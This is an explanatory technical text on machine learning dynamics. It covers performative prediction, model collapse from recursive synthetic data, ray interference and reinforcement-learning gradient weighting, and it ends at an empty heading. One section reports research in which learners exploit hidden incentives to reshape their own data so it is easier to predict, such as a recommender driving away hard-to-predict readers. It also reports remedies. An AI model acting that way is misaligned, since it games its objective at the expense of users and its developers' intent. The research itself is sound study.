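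If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose a forecaster chooses a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1 under squared loss, and the outcome is 0 if $\theta\ge\frac12$ and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The optimum is $\frac12$, but there is no stable point, because every forecast produces an outcome that a different forecast would have matched better.

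That map has a jump, so no finite $\varepsilon$ describes it. But weak, smooth feedback can also prevent convergence if the loss has no curvature. Perdomo and colleagues take the loss $\beta y\theta$, with $\theta$ between $-1$ and 1 and an outcome $y=\varepsilon\theta$. The best response is $-1$ for any positive $\theta$ and 1 for any negative one, so retraining keeps jumping between $-1$ and 1 however small $\varepsilon$ is. Strong convexity mainly makes training faster when the data is fixed, but convergence depends on it when the model changes the data.

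The theorem doesn't show how good the stable point is, but Perdomo and colleagues also prove that every stable point lies within $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ of every optimum, where $L_z$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data point. In the coin example, this bound is 0.4 and the actual distance is 0.083. Finding the optimum can be much harder than finding a stable point, because $F$ can be concave even when all the theorem's conditions hold, and the developer usually doesn't know the distribution map.

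### Hidden incentives to change the data

A learner that makes its data easier to predict is often cheating. A news recommender can raise its accuracy by predicting clicks better, or by driving away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call self-induced shifts auto-induced distributional shift. They call an incentive to cause such shifts hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist. Retraining hides the incentive in the coin example because each round treats the existing data as fixed.

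Krueger and colleagues tested whether a change to the training procedure can reveal such an incentive. In their supervised test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both have mean zero, so the intended answer is zero for each. But whenever the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly zero at the next step, which makes it easy to predict. Ordinary gradient descent passed the test by almost never exploiting this.

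The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed. Their gradients still pointed towards zero, but a learner that happened to predict more than 0.5 had lower losses later, so the procedure copied it. Selecting learners by their results therefore favors predictions that lower later losses, an effect the gradients don't include.

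The second test was a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action. Defecting raises the current reward by 0.5 but lowers the next one by 1. An agent with a discount factor of zero should always defect, since it ignores future rewards. Agents trained with REINFORCE did, but under population-based training they often cooperated.

Even without a population, Q-learning with a zero discount factor cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. The algorithm tends to repeat its last action, so it mostly cooperates on steps that follow cooperation, when rewards are higher. It therefore overestimates the immediate benefit of cooperating.

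Krueger and colleagues tried to remedy this with context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from its actions. This reduced failures in both tests to almost the level of ordinary training, although with ten learners and selection after every step they still saw up to 20 per cent cooperation.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which showing readers an article increased their interest in similar ones, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. At equal accuracy, it caused more shift than ordinary training above 60 per cent accuracy and less below that. Context swapping did not help here. Because the researchers built the feedback into the simulation, these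 experiments can show that the training procedure affects the amount of shift, but not how often real recommenders behave this way.

### Stability under strong feedback

The condition $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$ excludes many real systems. Public schools, for example, often give extra support to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. A tiny change in the prediction can then greatly change a student's outcome, so the distribution map is discontinuous.

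Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove a result about no-regret algorithms that holds for any distribution map. An algorithm's regret is the total loss of the models it deployed minus the total loss, on the same data, of the best single model chosen in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm's average regret per round goes to zero, whatever the data. Suppose such an algorithm has deployed $T$ models, and the developer from then on picks one of them at random for each prediction. On average, no single model could beat this mixture by more than $\text{Regret}_T/T$ on the data that the mixture induces.

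The proof works because no-regret guarantees hold even against an adversary who sees each model before choosing the data, and a population that reacts to predictions is one such adversary. For gradient descent, the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ on convex losses and roughly in proportion to $1/T$ on strongly convex losses.

Suppose the forecaster whose outcomes alternate retrains on all past outcomes instead of only the latest one. If the first outcome is 0, the forecasts run 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching 1/2. The outcomes are then half zeros and half ones, and no fixed forecast would have done better on them. The mixture is also close to optimal in this case, but not in general. For example, the same procedure applied to the biased coin still ends up near 0.25.

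Running a no-regret algorithm can require very many deployments, but a company may be able to release a new model only a few dozen times a year. A companion paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), reduces the number to about $d\log(1/\delta)$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $\delta$ is the permitted gap. Each deployment reveals the average gradient on the data that the deployed model induces, which lets their algorithm discard a large part of the remaining parameter space. At the end, the algorithm calculates how much weight each deployed model should get. Farina and Perdomo also prove that, for small gaps, no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

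They also show that the mixture is unnecessary when $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma\le1$, because averaging the parameters of its models gives a single stable model. Well above that limit, finding a single stable model can be computationally intractable.

These guarantees require a convex loss, so they don't cover neural networks. Farina and Perdomo give a non-convex example in which a single model beats any mixture by at least 1/4. Even if the guarantees did apply, a number of deployments proportional to $d$ would be impractical for a model with millions of parameters.

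### Which signals survive

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, argues that when a model strongly influences its own data, retraining tends towards the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, rather than reinforcing whatever the first model happened to predict, as one might expect.

His main example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. It displays videos with high predictions more prominently, which increases their watch time. Let the average watch time be $a\,q(x)+b\,f_t(x)$, where $q(x)$ is the quality of video $x$ and $f_t(x)$ is the current prediction. Retraining under squared loss gives

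$$f_{t+1}(x)=a\,q(x)+b\,f_t(x)$$

With $a=0.1$ and $b=0.9$, the current prediction has nine times the weight of quality. But the first model's influence is multiplied by 0.9 each round, so less than a tenth of it remains after 22 rounds. Quality contributes again every round, so the predictions converge to $a\,q/(1-b)$, which equals $q$ here.

If $b$ is above 1, the predictions grow without limit. Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions prevents this. Adding $c f(x)^2$ to the loss divides the right-hand side by $1+c$, so retraining converges whenever $|b|<1+c$. With $a=0.1$, $b=2$ and $c=1.5$, the predictions converge to $0.2q$, which is too low but still ranks the videos correctly.

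One can also find the stable point without waiting for convergence. The first two changes in the coin example are 0.2 and 0.04, and dividing the second by the first gives the feedback strength, 0.2. The stable point is therefore $0.2/(1-0.2)=0.25$. This shortcut works only if the updates are exact and the feedback strength stays constant across rounds.

The ranking can be wrong if feedback is stronger for some videos than for others, as Hardt's formula for unequal feedback shows. If quality contributes 0.1 to one video's watch time and the feedback strength is 0.9, the prediction for that video settles at 1. If quality contributes 0.3 to another's but the feedback strength is only 0.5, that prediction settles at 0.6, so the worse video ranks higher. Hardt also assumes that every kind of item keeps appearing in the data, which is not true when a bank refuses certain applicants.

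### Models trained on their own output

Generative models, which produce text or images, can end up in the same loop. Their output spreads across the web, where developers collect new training data, and some developers train on it deliberately. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues argued in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that training on such output can ruin a model over successive generations. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarizes their work and related studies as finding that recursive training can erode the tails of the distribution (its rare cases) and reduce diversity.

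Retraining a model on its own output doesn't by itself cause collapse. Hardt considers a language model that perfectly reproduces the distribution of its training data. If those data consist entirely of the model's own output, retraining leaves it unchanged, so every model is performatively stable, regardless of its quality.

Collapse requires errors that build up from one generation to the next. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of these errors: the training sample is finite, the model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may not find the best fit. Suppose a word has probability 1/1000, and each generation trains on 1,000 words produced by the last. Even if the model matches the observed frequencies exactly, there is about a 37 per cent chance that the word is missing from the first sample. If it is missing, its probability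 becomes zero and it can never return. After five generations, the chance that it has disappeared is about 73 per cent.

This example throws away the old data every time, which developers rarely do. In the best-known reply to the collapse results, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) argue that the loop behaves very differently if the original real data stay in the training set and synthetic data accumulate alongside them.

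The difference appears even when a model only estimates an average. Suppose each generation draws a batch of the same size, only the first batch is real, and the average of one batch has an error variance of $v$. If every new batch replaces the old one, the errors add up, and after 100 batches the variance is $100v$. If all batches stay in the pool, the error in the $k$th batch gets a weight of only $1/k$, so the variance is $v\,(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots)$, which never exceeds $1.65v$.

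Whether accumulation avoids collapse depends on the definition of collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as a loss well above what the same amount of real data would give. With 100 real batches, the variance would be $0.01v$, about 1/160 of the variance in the accumulated pool. Accumulation stops the error from growing without limit, but by this definition the model has still collapsed.

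Adding fresh real data can also remove old errors. Hardt shows that if each training set mixes a share $s$ of real data with output from the latest model, the remaining error is multiplied by $1-s$ each round. The model still reaches the true distribution if the share declines in proportion to $1/t$ over rounds $t$, but not if it declines in proportion to $1/t^2$, which is too fast.

Keeping all the old synthetic data protects against new sampling errors but preserves old ones, which makes this correction much slower. If one tenth of each addition to the pool is real, the error eventually falls only as $t^{-0.1}$, where $t$ is the number of rounds, so halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

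Hardt's calculations assume perfect training on unlimited data. In practice, each round adds some error. If these errors all point in the same direction and a tenth of the data is fresh, the total error settles at ten times that of a single round. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) examined diffusion models, which generate images by turning random noise into samples step by step, and found that with 10 per cent fresh data the model's distribution gradually spread out. A small share of real data is therefore enough in theory only if each round of training is accurate.

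As of late 2026, researchers broadly agree that training only on synthetic data from the previous model leads to collapse, and that enough real data can prevent it. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* notes that even accumulating data prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions, and that biased sample selection can speed it up. Good selection can help, however. *SynthSentry* (2026) describes methods that filter or correct synthetic data using a verifier, correctness labels or human preferences, which all add information the model's own output lacks. But it notes that existing remedies assume the developer controls the loop, knows which model produced the data, or has labels. A developer who trains on unlabelled text from the web may meet none of these conditions.

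## Why weak policies learn slowly

Suppose that one action in a bandit is correct and gives a reward of 1, and that all the others give 0. If the policy chooses the correct action with probability $u$, its average reward is $u$, so the exact gradient for that action's logit is $u(1-u)$. A supervised learner is given the correct action and minimises the cross-entropy loss, $-\log u$, whose gradient pushes the same logit up by $1-u$.

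At $u=0.01$, the push is 0.0099 under reward and 0.99 under supervision. The extra factor of $u$ comes from the data, because only a fraction $u$ of the actions REINFORCE samples are correct. Each correct sample raises the logit by $1-u$, just as supervised training does, while the rest earn no reward and so change nothing.

To see how much time this costs, suppose that only this logit moves, and treat training as continuous with a step size of one. A change in the logit changes $u$ by $u(1-u)$ times as much, so $u$ grows at the rate

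$$\dot u=u^2(1-u)^2\ \text{ under reward,}\qquad \dot u=u(1-u)^2\ \text{ under supervision.}$$

Integrating from a starting probability $u_0$ up to one half gives

$$T_{\text{reward}}=\frac{1}{u_0}+2\log\frac{1-u_0}{u_0}-\frac{1}{1-u_0},\qquad T_{\text{sup}}=2+\log\frac{1-u_0}{u_0}-\frac{1}{1-u_0}$$

| Starting probability | Time under reward | Time under supervision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.3 | 3.1 |
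| 0.01 | 108 | 5.6 |
| 0.001 | 1,013 | 7.9 |

Making the correct action ten times rarer multiplies the training time by eight to ten when learning from reward, but adds only two or three units under supervision. Nearly half of the 108 units pass while the action's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.02, so the learning curve looks flat for a long time and then rises sharply. Learning can go worse when several actions earn partial reward, because the best action can then become rarer even under exact gradients.

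The result also holds beyond the single-logit case. In *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?*, Lin and Ie (2026) prove that for any differentiable model, raising $u$ by training on reward takes time at least proportional to $1/u_0$, as long as the gradient of $\log u$ stays bounded. If that gradient is also bounded away from zero, training on $-\log u$ takes time proportional to $\log(1/u_0)$. Both proofs use exact gradients, so sampling noise doesn't cause the difference.

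A larger learning rate doesn't solve slow learning either, because it applies to every task at once. A rate a hundred times higher would suit a task the model solves 1 per cent of the time, but could wreck training on one it solves half the time.

### Two problems with a shared parameter

A network usually learns many things at once with the same parameters. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, show how this sharing can turn a slow start into a long plateau in the middle of training. (The name comes from one of their plots, which looks a bit like a ray fish.)

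Their smallest example is a bandit with two contexts and two actions. Action 1 is correct in context 1, and action 2 is correct in context 2. Each context has its own parameter, $\theta_1$ or $\theta_2$, and both share a bias $b$ that favours action 1 everywhere. With $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, the probabilities of choosing correctly are $J_1=\sigma(\theta_1+b)$ and $J_2=\sigma(\theta_2-b)$. Their gradients with respect to $(\theta_1,\theta_2,b)$ are

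$$\nabla J_1=J_1(1-J_1)\,(1,0,1),\qquad \nabla J_2=J_2(1-J_2)\,(0,1,-1)$$

The cosine of the angle between these gradients is $-\frac12$ wherever training happens to be, because the two contexts always pull the bias in opposite directions. Write $g_k=J_k(1-J_k)$. If training follows the gradient of $J_1+J_2$, then

$$\dot J_1=g_1(2g_1-g_2),\qquad \dot J_2=g_2(2g_2-g_1)$$

Context 1 therefore gets worse whenever $g_2$ is more than twice $g_1$. Schaul and colleagues call this a winner-take-all region. For example, if the policy starts with $J_1=0.05$ and $J_2=0.2$, then $g_1=0.0475$ and $g_2=0.16$, and $J_1$ falls to about 0.008 and starts to recover only when $J_2$ has passed 0.98. By the formula for a single action, climbing to one half takes about 25 time units from 0.05 but about 134 from 0.008, so context 2's small initial lead has made context 1 much harder to learn.

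At $J_1=0,\ J_2=1$ the gradient is zero, because the policy produces no correct samples to learn from in the first context and has nothing left to learn in the second. This is a saddle point, so training can still improve the policy by moving away from it, but progress nearby is very slow. The total $J_1+J_2$ rises, flattens near the saddle, and then rises again. At the flattest point, where $J_2=1-J_1$, its slope is $2J_1^2(1-J_1)^2$. If the weaker context has a success probability of 0.01 there, the slope is about 0.0002.

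Supervised training has the same bias and the same cosine of $-\frac12$, but it doesn't plateau. The two contexts push on the bias in proportion to $1-J_1$ and $1-J_2$, so the weaker one pushes harder. Starting from 0.05 and 0.2, both contexts improve immediately. If one context is far ahead, it may briefly get worse while the other catches up, which is the reverse of what happens under reward.

### Removing one cause at a time

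Schaul and colleagues calculate that a policy starting close to zero in both contexts has a 59 per cent chance of starting in a winner-take-all region, assuming every angle of the starting point $(J_1, J_2)$ is equally likely. In simulations that started with $J_1+J_2=0.2$, 20 per cent of on-policy runs crossed a plateau with a slope of $10^{-5}$ or less. By the formula above, the weaker context succeeds only about 0.2 per cent of the time at that slope. Even a slope of $10^{-4}$ made training about ten times slower than when both contexts improved together.

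These very flat plateaus disappeared when the researchers removed either cause. Giving each context its own network, or its own entries in a table, removed the interference. Choosing actions uniformly at random while still training the policy, or training it with supervision, meant that useful data no longer depended on current performance. However, the measurements exclude slow progress near the start. Separate networks prevent one context from suppressing the other, but a context that starts at 0.001 still needs the same thousand time units.

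Random exploration is also less useful when there are many possible outputs. With two actions it is correct half the time, but a language model that chose tokens at random would almost never finish a correct proof. The remedy works only because the update does not account for where the samples came from. If the learner weighted each sample by its probability under the policy divided by its probability under random choice, the average update would again be $u(1-u)$, and learning would start slowly.

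With eight contexts and eight actions, the policy typically learned roughly three contexts before it hit the first plateau, and then learned the rest one at a time. Each plateau took exponentially longer to cross than the one before. Schaul and colleagues suggest two explanations. Learning the other contexts has been lowering performance on the last ones, so they start from a very low success probability. Each step towards learning a new context may also damage the ones already learned, which then pull the parameters back.

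### Which tasks have this problem

Ray interference occurs only when some parts of a task pull shared parameters in opposing directions and a part that the policy cannot do produces almost no learning signal. Schaul and colleagues prove that plateaus follow under fairly general smoothness assumptions, and in their bandit problem, deeper or wider networks made no qualitative difference. Their evidence for large tasks is much weaker. They only hypothesise that interfering skills cause the plateaus seen in Atari games, and they point out that some multi-task agents show no visible plateaus. One possible reason is that learning one skill can help an agent learn another.

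A flat learning curve isn't enough to diagnose ray interference, since deep supervised networks can plateau too. Schaul and colleagues suggest training a separate network on each part of the task, using the same fixed data, and checking whether the plateau disappears.

Training can also plateau at the start without interference. In *The RL Perceptron* (2023), Patel, Lee and colleagues analyse a perceptron, the simplest neural network, that makes $T$ left-or-right decisions and earns a reward only if all of them are correct. They show that when the inputs have very many dimensions, the average rate at which it approaches the correct rule contains the factor $P^{T-1}$, where $P$ is the probability of getting one decision right. With random guessing and $T=12$, this factor is $0.5^{11}$, or about 0.0005. Raising $P$ to 0.6 makes the factor more than seven times larger.

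Expected reward therefore stays near zero and then jumps, and the plateau lasts longer as $T$ increases. The same perceptron has no such plateau under supervised learning, where it is given the correct answer to each decision. Unlike in most reinforcement learning, the perceptron's decisions don't affect its later inputs. This makes the model a cleaner test of rare rewards, but it doesn't cover cases where a weak agent never reaches the later parts of a task.

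Patel and colleagues also found that the obvious ways of shortening the plateau have drawbacks. Punishing failure gives the perceptron something to learn from at once, but a large penalty can trap it at poor performance. Rewarding episodes that contain some wrong decisions speeds up early learning but lowers the final accuracy. They saw the same trade-off in Bossfight, a video game in which the agent must dodge projectiles. Agents trained with four lives learned faster than agents trained with one, but the agents trained with one eventually did better when both played with one life. Gradually lengthening the episodes as the perceptron improves is more promising, and the equations give the best schedule.

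The closest test for language models is in *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026). *POPE* trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 256 mathematics problems that it had failed to solve in 128 attempts, either alone or mixed with 256 problems that it already solved about 30 per cent of the time. With the mixture, the model improved faster on the hard problems at first, but then levelled off below what it achieved when trained on the hard problems alone. Mixing in problems that it solved 60 per cent of the time gave even worse results.

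They then trained on just one hard and one easy problem. An unrelated easy problem greatly delayed progress on the hard one, while a closely related one did less harm. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether adding the related problem was better than training on the hard one alone. The delay fits ray interference, though success curves alone can't establish that the gradients conflict. Progress is also slow because a batch with no successes on a problem gives no gradient for it. Giving the model the first part of a human-written solution helped by making some successes likely, and the improvement carried over to the problem without the hint.

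### Maximising the logarithm of success

If the factor of $u$ slows learning down, one remedy is to divide it out. This is roughly what *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar and colleagues, February 2026) does with its method, MaxRL. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$, ordinary reinforcement learning maximises $p$, whereas MaxRL aims to maximise $\log p$. Its ideal gradient is

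$$\nabla\log p=\frac{1}{p}\nabla p$$

which is what supervised training would follow if one could compute the probability of a correct answer directly. Usually one can't, because the model can reach the same answer through countless lines of reasoning.

MaxRL estimates this gradient by sampling $N$ responses and averaging $\nabla\log\pi$ over the correct ones only. REINFORCE adds up the same terms but divides by $N$ instead of the number of successes, $K$. If one response out of 16 is correct, MaxRL gives it a weight of 1 and REINFORCE gives it a weight of 1/16.

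Dividing by $K$ is impossible when nothing succeeds, in which case the update is zero. So the method follows $\log p$ only approximately. The logarithm has the expansion

$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

where $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ responses all fail. Tajwar and colleagues prove that the average update is exactly the gradient of the first $N$ terms. With $N=1$ this is ordinary reinforcement learning, and with more responses it approaches maximum likelihood. The gradient of $p$ gets the weight

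$$w(p)=\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}$$

For the single logit, this makes the push $(1-u)$ times the probability that at least one of the $N$ responses is correct. With $N=16$, going from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 10 time units, compared with 108 under ordinary reward and 5.6 under supervision. Starting from 0.001, it takes about 68, far less than the 1,013 under ordinary reward. But when success is much rarer than one in $N$, the time is again roughly proportional to $1/u_0$, though smaller by a factor of about $N$ than under ordinary reward.

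GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular algorithm for training language models, also changes the weights. It samples a group of responses to the same problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates that GRPO with 16 responses per group multiplies the ordinary gradient by about 3.16 at a success probability of 0.05 and by 1.87 at 0.5. The other GRPO entries below come from the same kind of calculation.

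| Success probability | Ordinary reward | GRPO, 16 responses | MaxRL, 16 responses | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 3.6 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 3.2 | 11.2 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

GRPO favours hard problems much less than MaxRL does, and it gives equal weight to problems the model almost always solves and problems it almost always fails. These weights multiply the gradient of the success rate, $\nabla p$, which is small at both extremes. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that the limit on the size of a GRPO update is highest when half the responses succeed. According to *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), the MaxRL update instead scales with $1-p$, as in supervised learning.

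### Gains and costs

In one experiment, Tajwar and colleagues trained the same kind of image classifier on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, in three ways: with ordinary cross-entropy, with REINFORCE on a reward of 1 for guessing the right class, and with MaxRL on the same reward. A classifier that guesses at random starts with a probability of $p=0.001$ of being right. REINFORCE made no meaningful progress even with many guesses per image, whereas MaxRL with enough guesses closely matched cross-entropy. REINFORCE and MaxRL both trained on the model's own guesses, so self-generated data can't fully explain why REINFORCE failed. It failed largely because expected reward gives so little weight to rare successes.

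The advantage also appears in tasks where exact supervised training is unavailable. Tajwar and colleagues gave a small model some supervised training so that it could solve a few mazes, then trained it on a million different ones. MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze did better than a standard variant of REINFORCE with 128. They also trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using 16 responses per problem, and MaxRL matched or exceeded GRPO on four benchmarks. When a problem counted as solved if any of many attempts was correct, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts than GRPO. This reduction depends on having a perfect checker to pick out the correct attempt.

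MaxRL can be slower at first. When a model with 360 million parameters trained repeatedly on a fixed set of school math problems, the other methods peaked after about 10 passes through the data, and MaxRL overtook them only after about 30. MaxRL also needs rewards of 0 or 1 and samples from the current policy. Tajwar and colleagues leave other rewards and off-policy training to future work.

More seriously, MaxRL learns nothing from a problem until at least one response is correct. Lin and Ie avoid this by using the known answer. After each sampled line of reasoning, they calculate the probability that the model would write the correct answer, even if it writes something else. Their method multiplies the ordinary gradient by $p^{-q}$, where $q=0$ gives expected reward and $q=1$ gives maximum likelihood.

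They tested it on question-answering tasks without telling the models what the task was or how to format an answer. For their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the estimated success probability was at most $10^{-8}$ on every problem in the first batch. GRPO scored zero on all three benchmarks, and so did their own method at $q=0$. Since their method could learn from failed responses, its score of zero suggests that the weighting mattered as well as the missing successes. At $q=0.75$, the model reached 30.5 per cent on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports.

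But a method that learns quickly from rare successes learns equally quickly from wrong labels. When Lin and Ie replaced a fifth of the FinQA training answers with wrong ones, accuracy fell from 21.9 to 15.6 per cent at $q=1$, but only from 30.5 to 29.6 per cent at $q=0.75$. They ran each noisy setting only once, though the theory predicts the same pattern. If 20 per cent of the labels for a question are wrong, maximum likelihood trains the model to give wrong answers 20 per cent of the time, while maximising expected reward favours the most common label. The slowness of ordinary reinforcement learning therefore has a benefit when some labels are wrong.

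## How sampling noise reinforces itself

A policy that rarely succeeds learns slowly even with an exact gradient. In practice, the learner estimates the gradient from samples of its current policy, so an unlucky sample can change which samples it gets next.

### The sampled gradient and its noise

After sampling one action $a$ with reward $r$, REINFORCE with a baseline $b$ moves the parameters by a step size $\alpha$ times

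$$g=(r-b)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a)$$

When the policy is a table of logits, each sample changes the sampled action's logit by $\alpha(r-b)(1-\pi(a))$ and every other logit $z_j$ by $-\alpha(r-b)\pi(j)$. The sampled action therefore becomes more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if its reward is below. The baseline can change from step to step, as long as it doesn't depend on the sampled action.

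Suppose that a bandit has two actions, or arms. The good arm pays 1, the bad arm pays 0, and the policy pulls the good arm with probability $p=\sigma(\theta)$. The estimate is then $(1-b)(1-p)$ after a pull of the good arm and $bp$ after a pull of the bad one. Its mean is $p(1-p)$ and its variance is

$$p(1-p)\,(1-p-b)^2$$

At $p=0.01$ without a baseline, the single-sample gradient estimate has a mean of 0.0099 and a standard deviation of about 0.099, ten times as large. The learner would have to average about a hundred samples per update to reduce the noise to the size of the gradient.

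In this example, the baseline $b=1-p$ removes the noise completely. In general, the baseline with the lowest variance is an average of the rewards, weighted by each action's probability times the squared length of its $\nabla\log\pi$. People usually use the value function instead, which here is $p$, but this can be noisier than using no baseline. At $p=0.9$, the variance is 0.0576 with the value function as baseline and 0.0009 without a baseline.

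GRPO uses the group's mean reward as its baseline, which estimates this value from the samples themselves. If one response out of 16 is correct, its reward is 15/16 above the mean and each of the others is 1/16 below it. If all 16 get the same reward, the update is zero. The group mean depends slightly on the sampled response because it includes that response's own reward. But before the division by the standard deviation, this only multiplies the expected gradient by 15/16, which is equivalent to taking a slightly smaller step.

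In supervised learning, a minibatch that happens to contain mostly mislabelled photographs makes the model worse, but the next minibatch comes from the same distribution and will tend to correct the error. In reinforcement learning, a misleading reward sample also changes the policy that generates later data, so the learner may less often sample the actions that would have corrected the error.

The standard theory of stochastic gradients doesn't account for this. If the gradient of $J$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, one step improves $J$ on average by at least

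$$\Big(\alpha-\frac{L\alpha^2}{2}\Big)\|\nabla J\|^2-\frac{L\alpha^2}{2}\operatorname{Var}[g]$$

This guarantee is the same for any two estimators with the same mean and variance. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows that two such estimators can still lead to very different policies.

### A two-armed bandit that gets stuck

Their simplest example uses natural policy gradient, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix

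$$F=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a)^\top\big]$$

This matrix measures how strongly the policy responds to small changes in its parameters, so the method takes larger steps where the policy barely responds. For the two arms, $F$ is $p(1-p)$, which cancels the same factor in the gradient. With exact gradients, $\theta$ therefore rises by $\alpha$ at every step, regardless of $p$. Raising $p$ from 0.01 to 0.5 takes 4.6 time units at a step size of one, compared with 108 for the ordinary gradient.

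The sampled version also divides by $p(1-p)$. It moves $\theta$ by $\alpha(1-b)/p$ after a pull of the good arm and by $\alpha b/(1-p)$ after a pull of the bad arm. Let the baseline be $-1$, the step size 0.1 and $p=0.01$.

| | Probability | Ordinary gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good arm pulled | 1% | +0.198 | +20 |
| Bad arm pulled | 99% | −0.001 | −0.101 |
| Mean step | | +0.001 | +0.1 |

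Subtracting a baseline of $-1$ is the same as adding 1 to every reward, so the bandit behaves exactly like one with rewards of 2 and 1 and no baseline. Even the worse arm's reward is above the baseline, so pulling that arm makes it more likely to be pulled again.

Both methods move in the right direction on average. But under the natural gradient, each pull of the bad arm lowers $\theta$ by at least 0.1 and cuts $p$, the probability of pulling the good arm, by nearly a tenth, so $p$ shrinks exponentially over a run of bad pulls. Starting from $p=0.01$, the probability that the policy never pulls the good arm again is about 90 per cent. Under the ordinary gradient, the steps shrink along with $p$, and the probability of going 1,000 steps without pulling the good arm is only about 0.1 per cent.

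The mean step of the natural gradient remains $+0.1$ even as most runs fail. After a hundred more pulls of the bad arm, the good arm has a probability of about one in 2.2 million, and pulling it would raise $\theta$ by about 440,000. These rare jumps keep the average correct, but a typical run never makes one. The variance of the step also grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0, which violates an assumption of the usual convergence proofs.

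Chung and colleagues ran this bandit 100 times at each of three step sizes, with 200 steps per run. The policy got stuck on the bad arm in 5 per cent of runs at the smallest step size, 14 per cent at the middle one and 22 per cent at the largest. Larger step sizes also made the policy settle on a single arm sooner.

They call it committal behaviour when an update makes whatever the learner just sampled more likely, whether or not it was good. Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 prevents this here. With $b=0.5$, for example, the bad arm's reward is below the baseline, so pulling either arm raises $\theta$.

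### When the least noisy baseline fails

Variance alone does not determine whether the policy learns to choose the good arm. The minimum-variance baseline, $b=1-p$, removes all the noise and solves the problem, but Chung and colleagues also studied what happens when a constant $\varepsilon$ is added to it. The variance depends only on $\varepsilon^2$, so $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ give equally noisy estimates, yet they can lead to different outcomes. For the two-armed bandit, Chung and colleagues proved that the policy can get stuck on the bad arm if $\varepsilon$ is below $-1$. If $\varepsilon$ is between $-1$ and 1, the policy converges to the good arm in probability, meaning that the chance of its being far from the optimum goes to zero. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 or above, they proved only that $\theta$ eventually exceeds any given level, though it may come back down.

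With three arms, even the minimum-variance baseline can let the policy settle on a suboptimal arm. In their experiment, the rewards were 1, 0.7 and 0, and the starting policy pulled the best arm only about 0.6 per cent of the time and the worst about 88 per cent. The researchers ran natural policy gradient 15 times with each of several baselines. With the minimum-variance baseline, some runs ended up on the second-best arm. When the researchers added 0.5 to that baseline, every run reached the best arm, although the gradient estimates were noisier. Subtracting 0.5 instead added exactly the same amount of noise, but some runs again ended up on the second-best arm.

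For natural policy gradient, the minimum-variance baseline averages the rewards with weights proportional to $1/\pi(a)$, so the rarest actions get the most weight. If the three arms have probabilities of 0.1, 0.89 and 0.01, the baseline is about 0.10, because the worst arm is the rarest. The second arm's reward of 0.7 is far above that, so each pull of the second arm makes it more likely to be pulled again.

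A baseline between the two best rewards, such as 0.85, prevents this. Pulling the best arm then raises its probability, and pulling either of the others lowers that arm's probability, so every update makes the best arm more likely. Chung and colleagues proved that such a baseline leads to the best arm with probability 1, despite its higher variance. But choosing it requires knowing roughly what the two best rewards are.

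The value function is a practical compromise as a baseline. It also led to the best arm in all 15 runs, though sometimes slowly. Late in training it tends to be higher than the minimum-variance baseline, because good actions have become likely and their gradients small. GRPO's group mean works similarly, since subtracting it prevents an update from raising the probability of every response in a group at once. A second-best response still gains probability while worse ones are common, but as it becomes more common, the mean approaches its reward and the updates favoring it shrink.

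Another remedy is to draw samples from a different policy that keeps trying every action, and to correct for the difference. Chung and colleagues proved that natural policy gradient then converges to the best arm in probability for any bounded baseline, as long as the smallest sampling probability falls more slowly than $1/\sqrt t$. This condition is easy to meet with three arms but impractical with the number of responses a language model can write. They also discuss an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading out its choices. The bonus can stop a policy from committing to a bad action, but it can also stop it from committing fully to the best one.

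### How fast a policy commits

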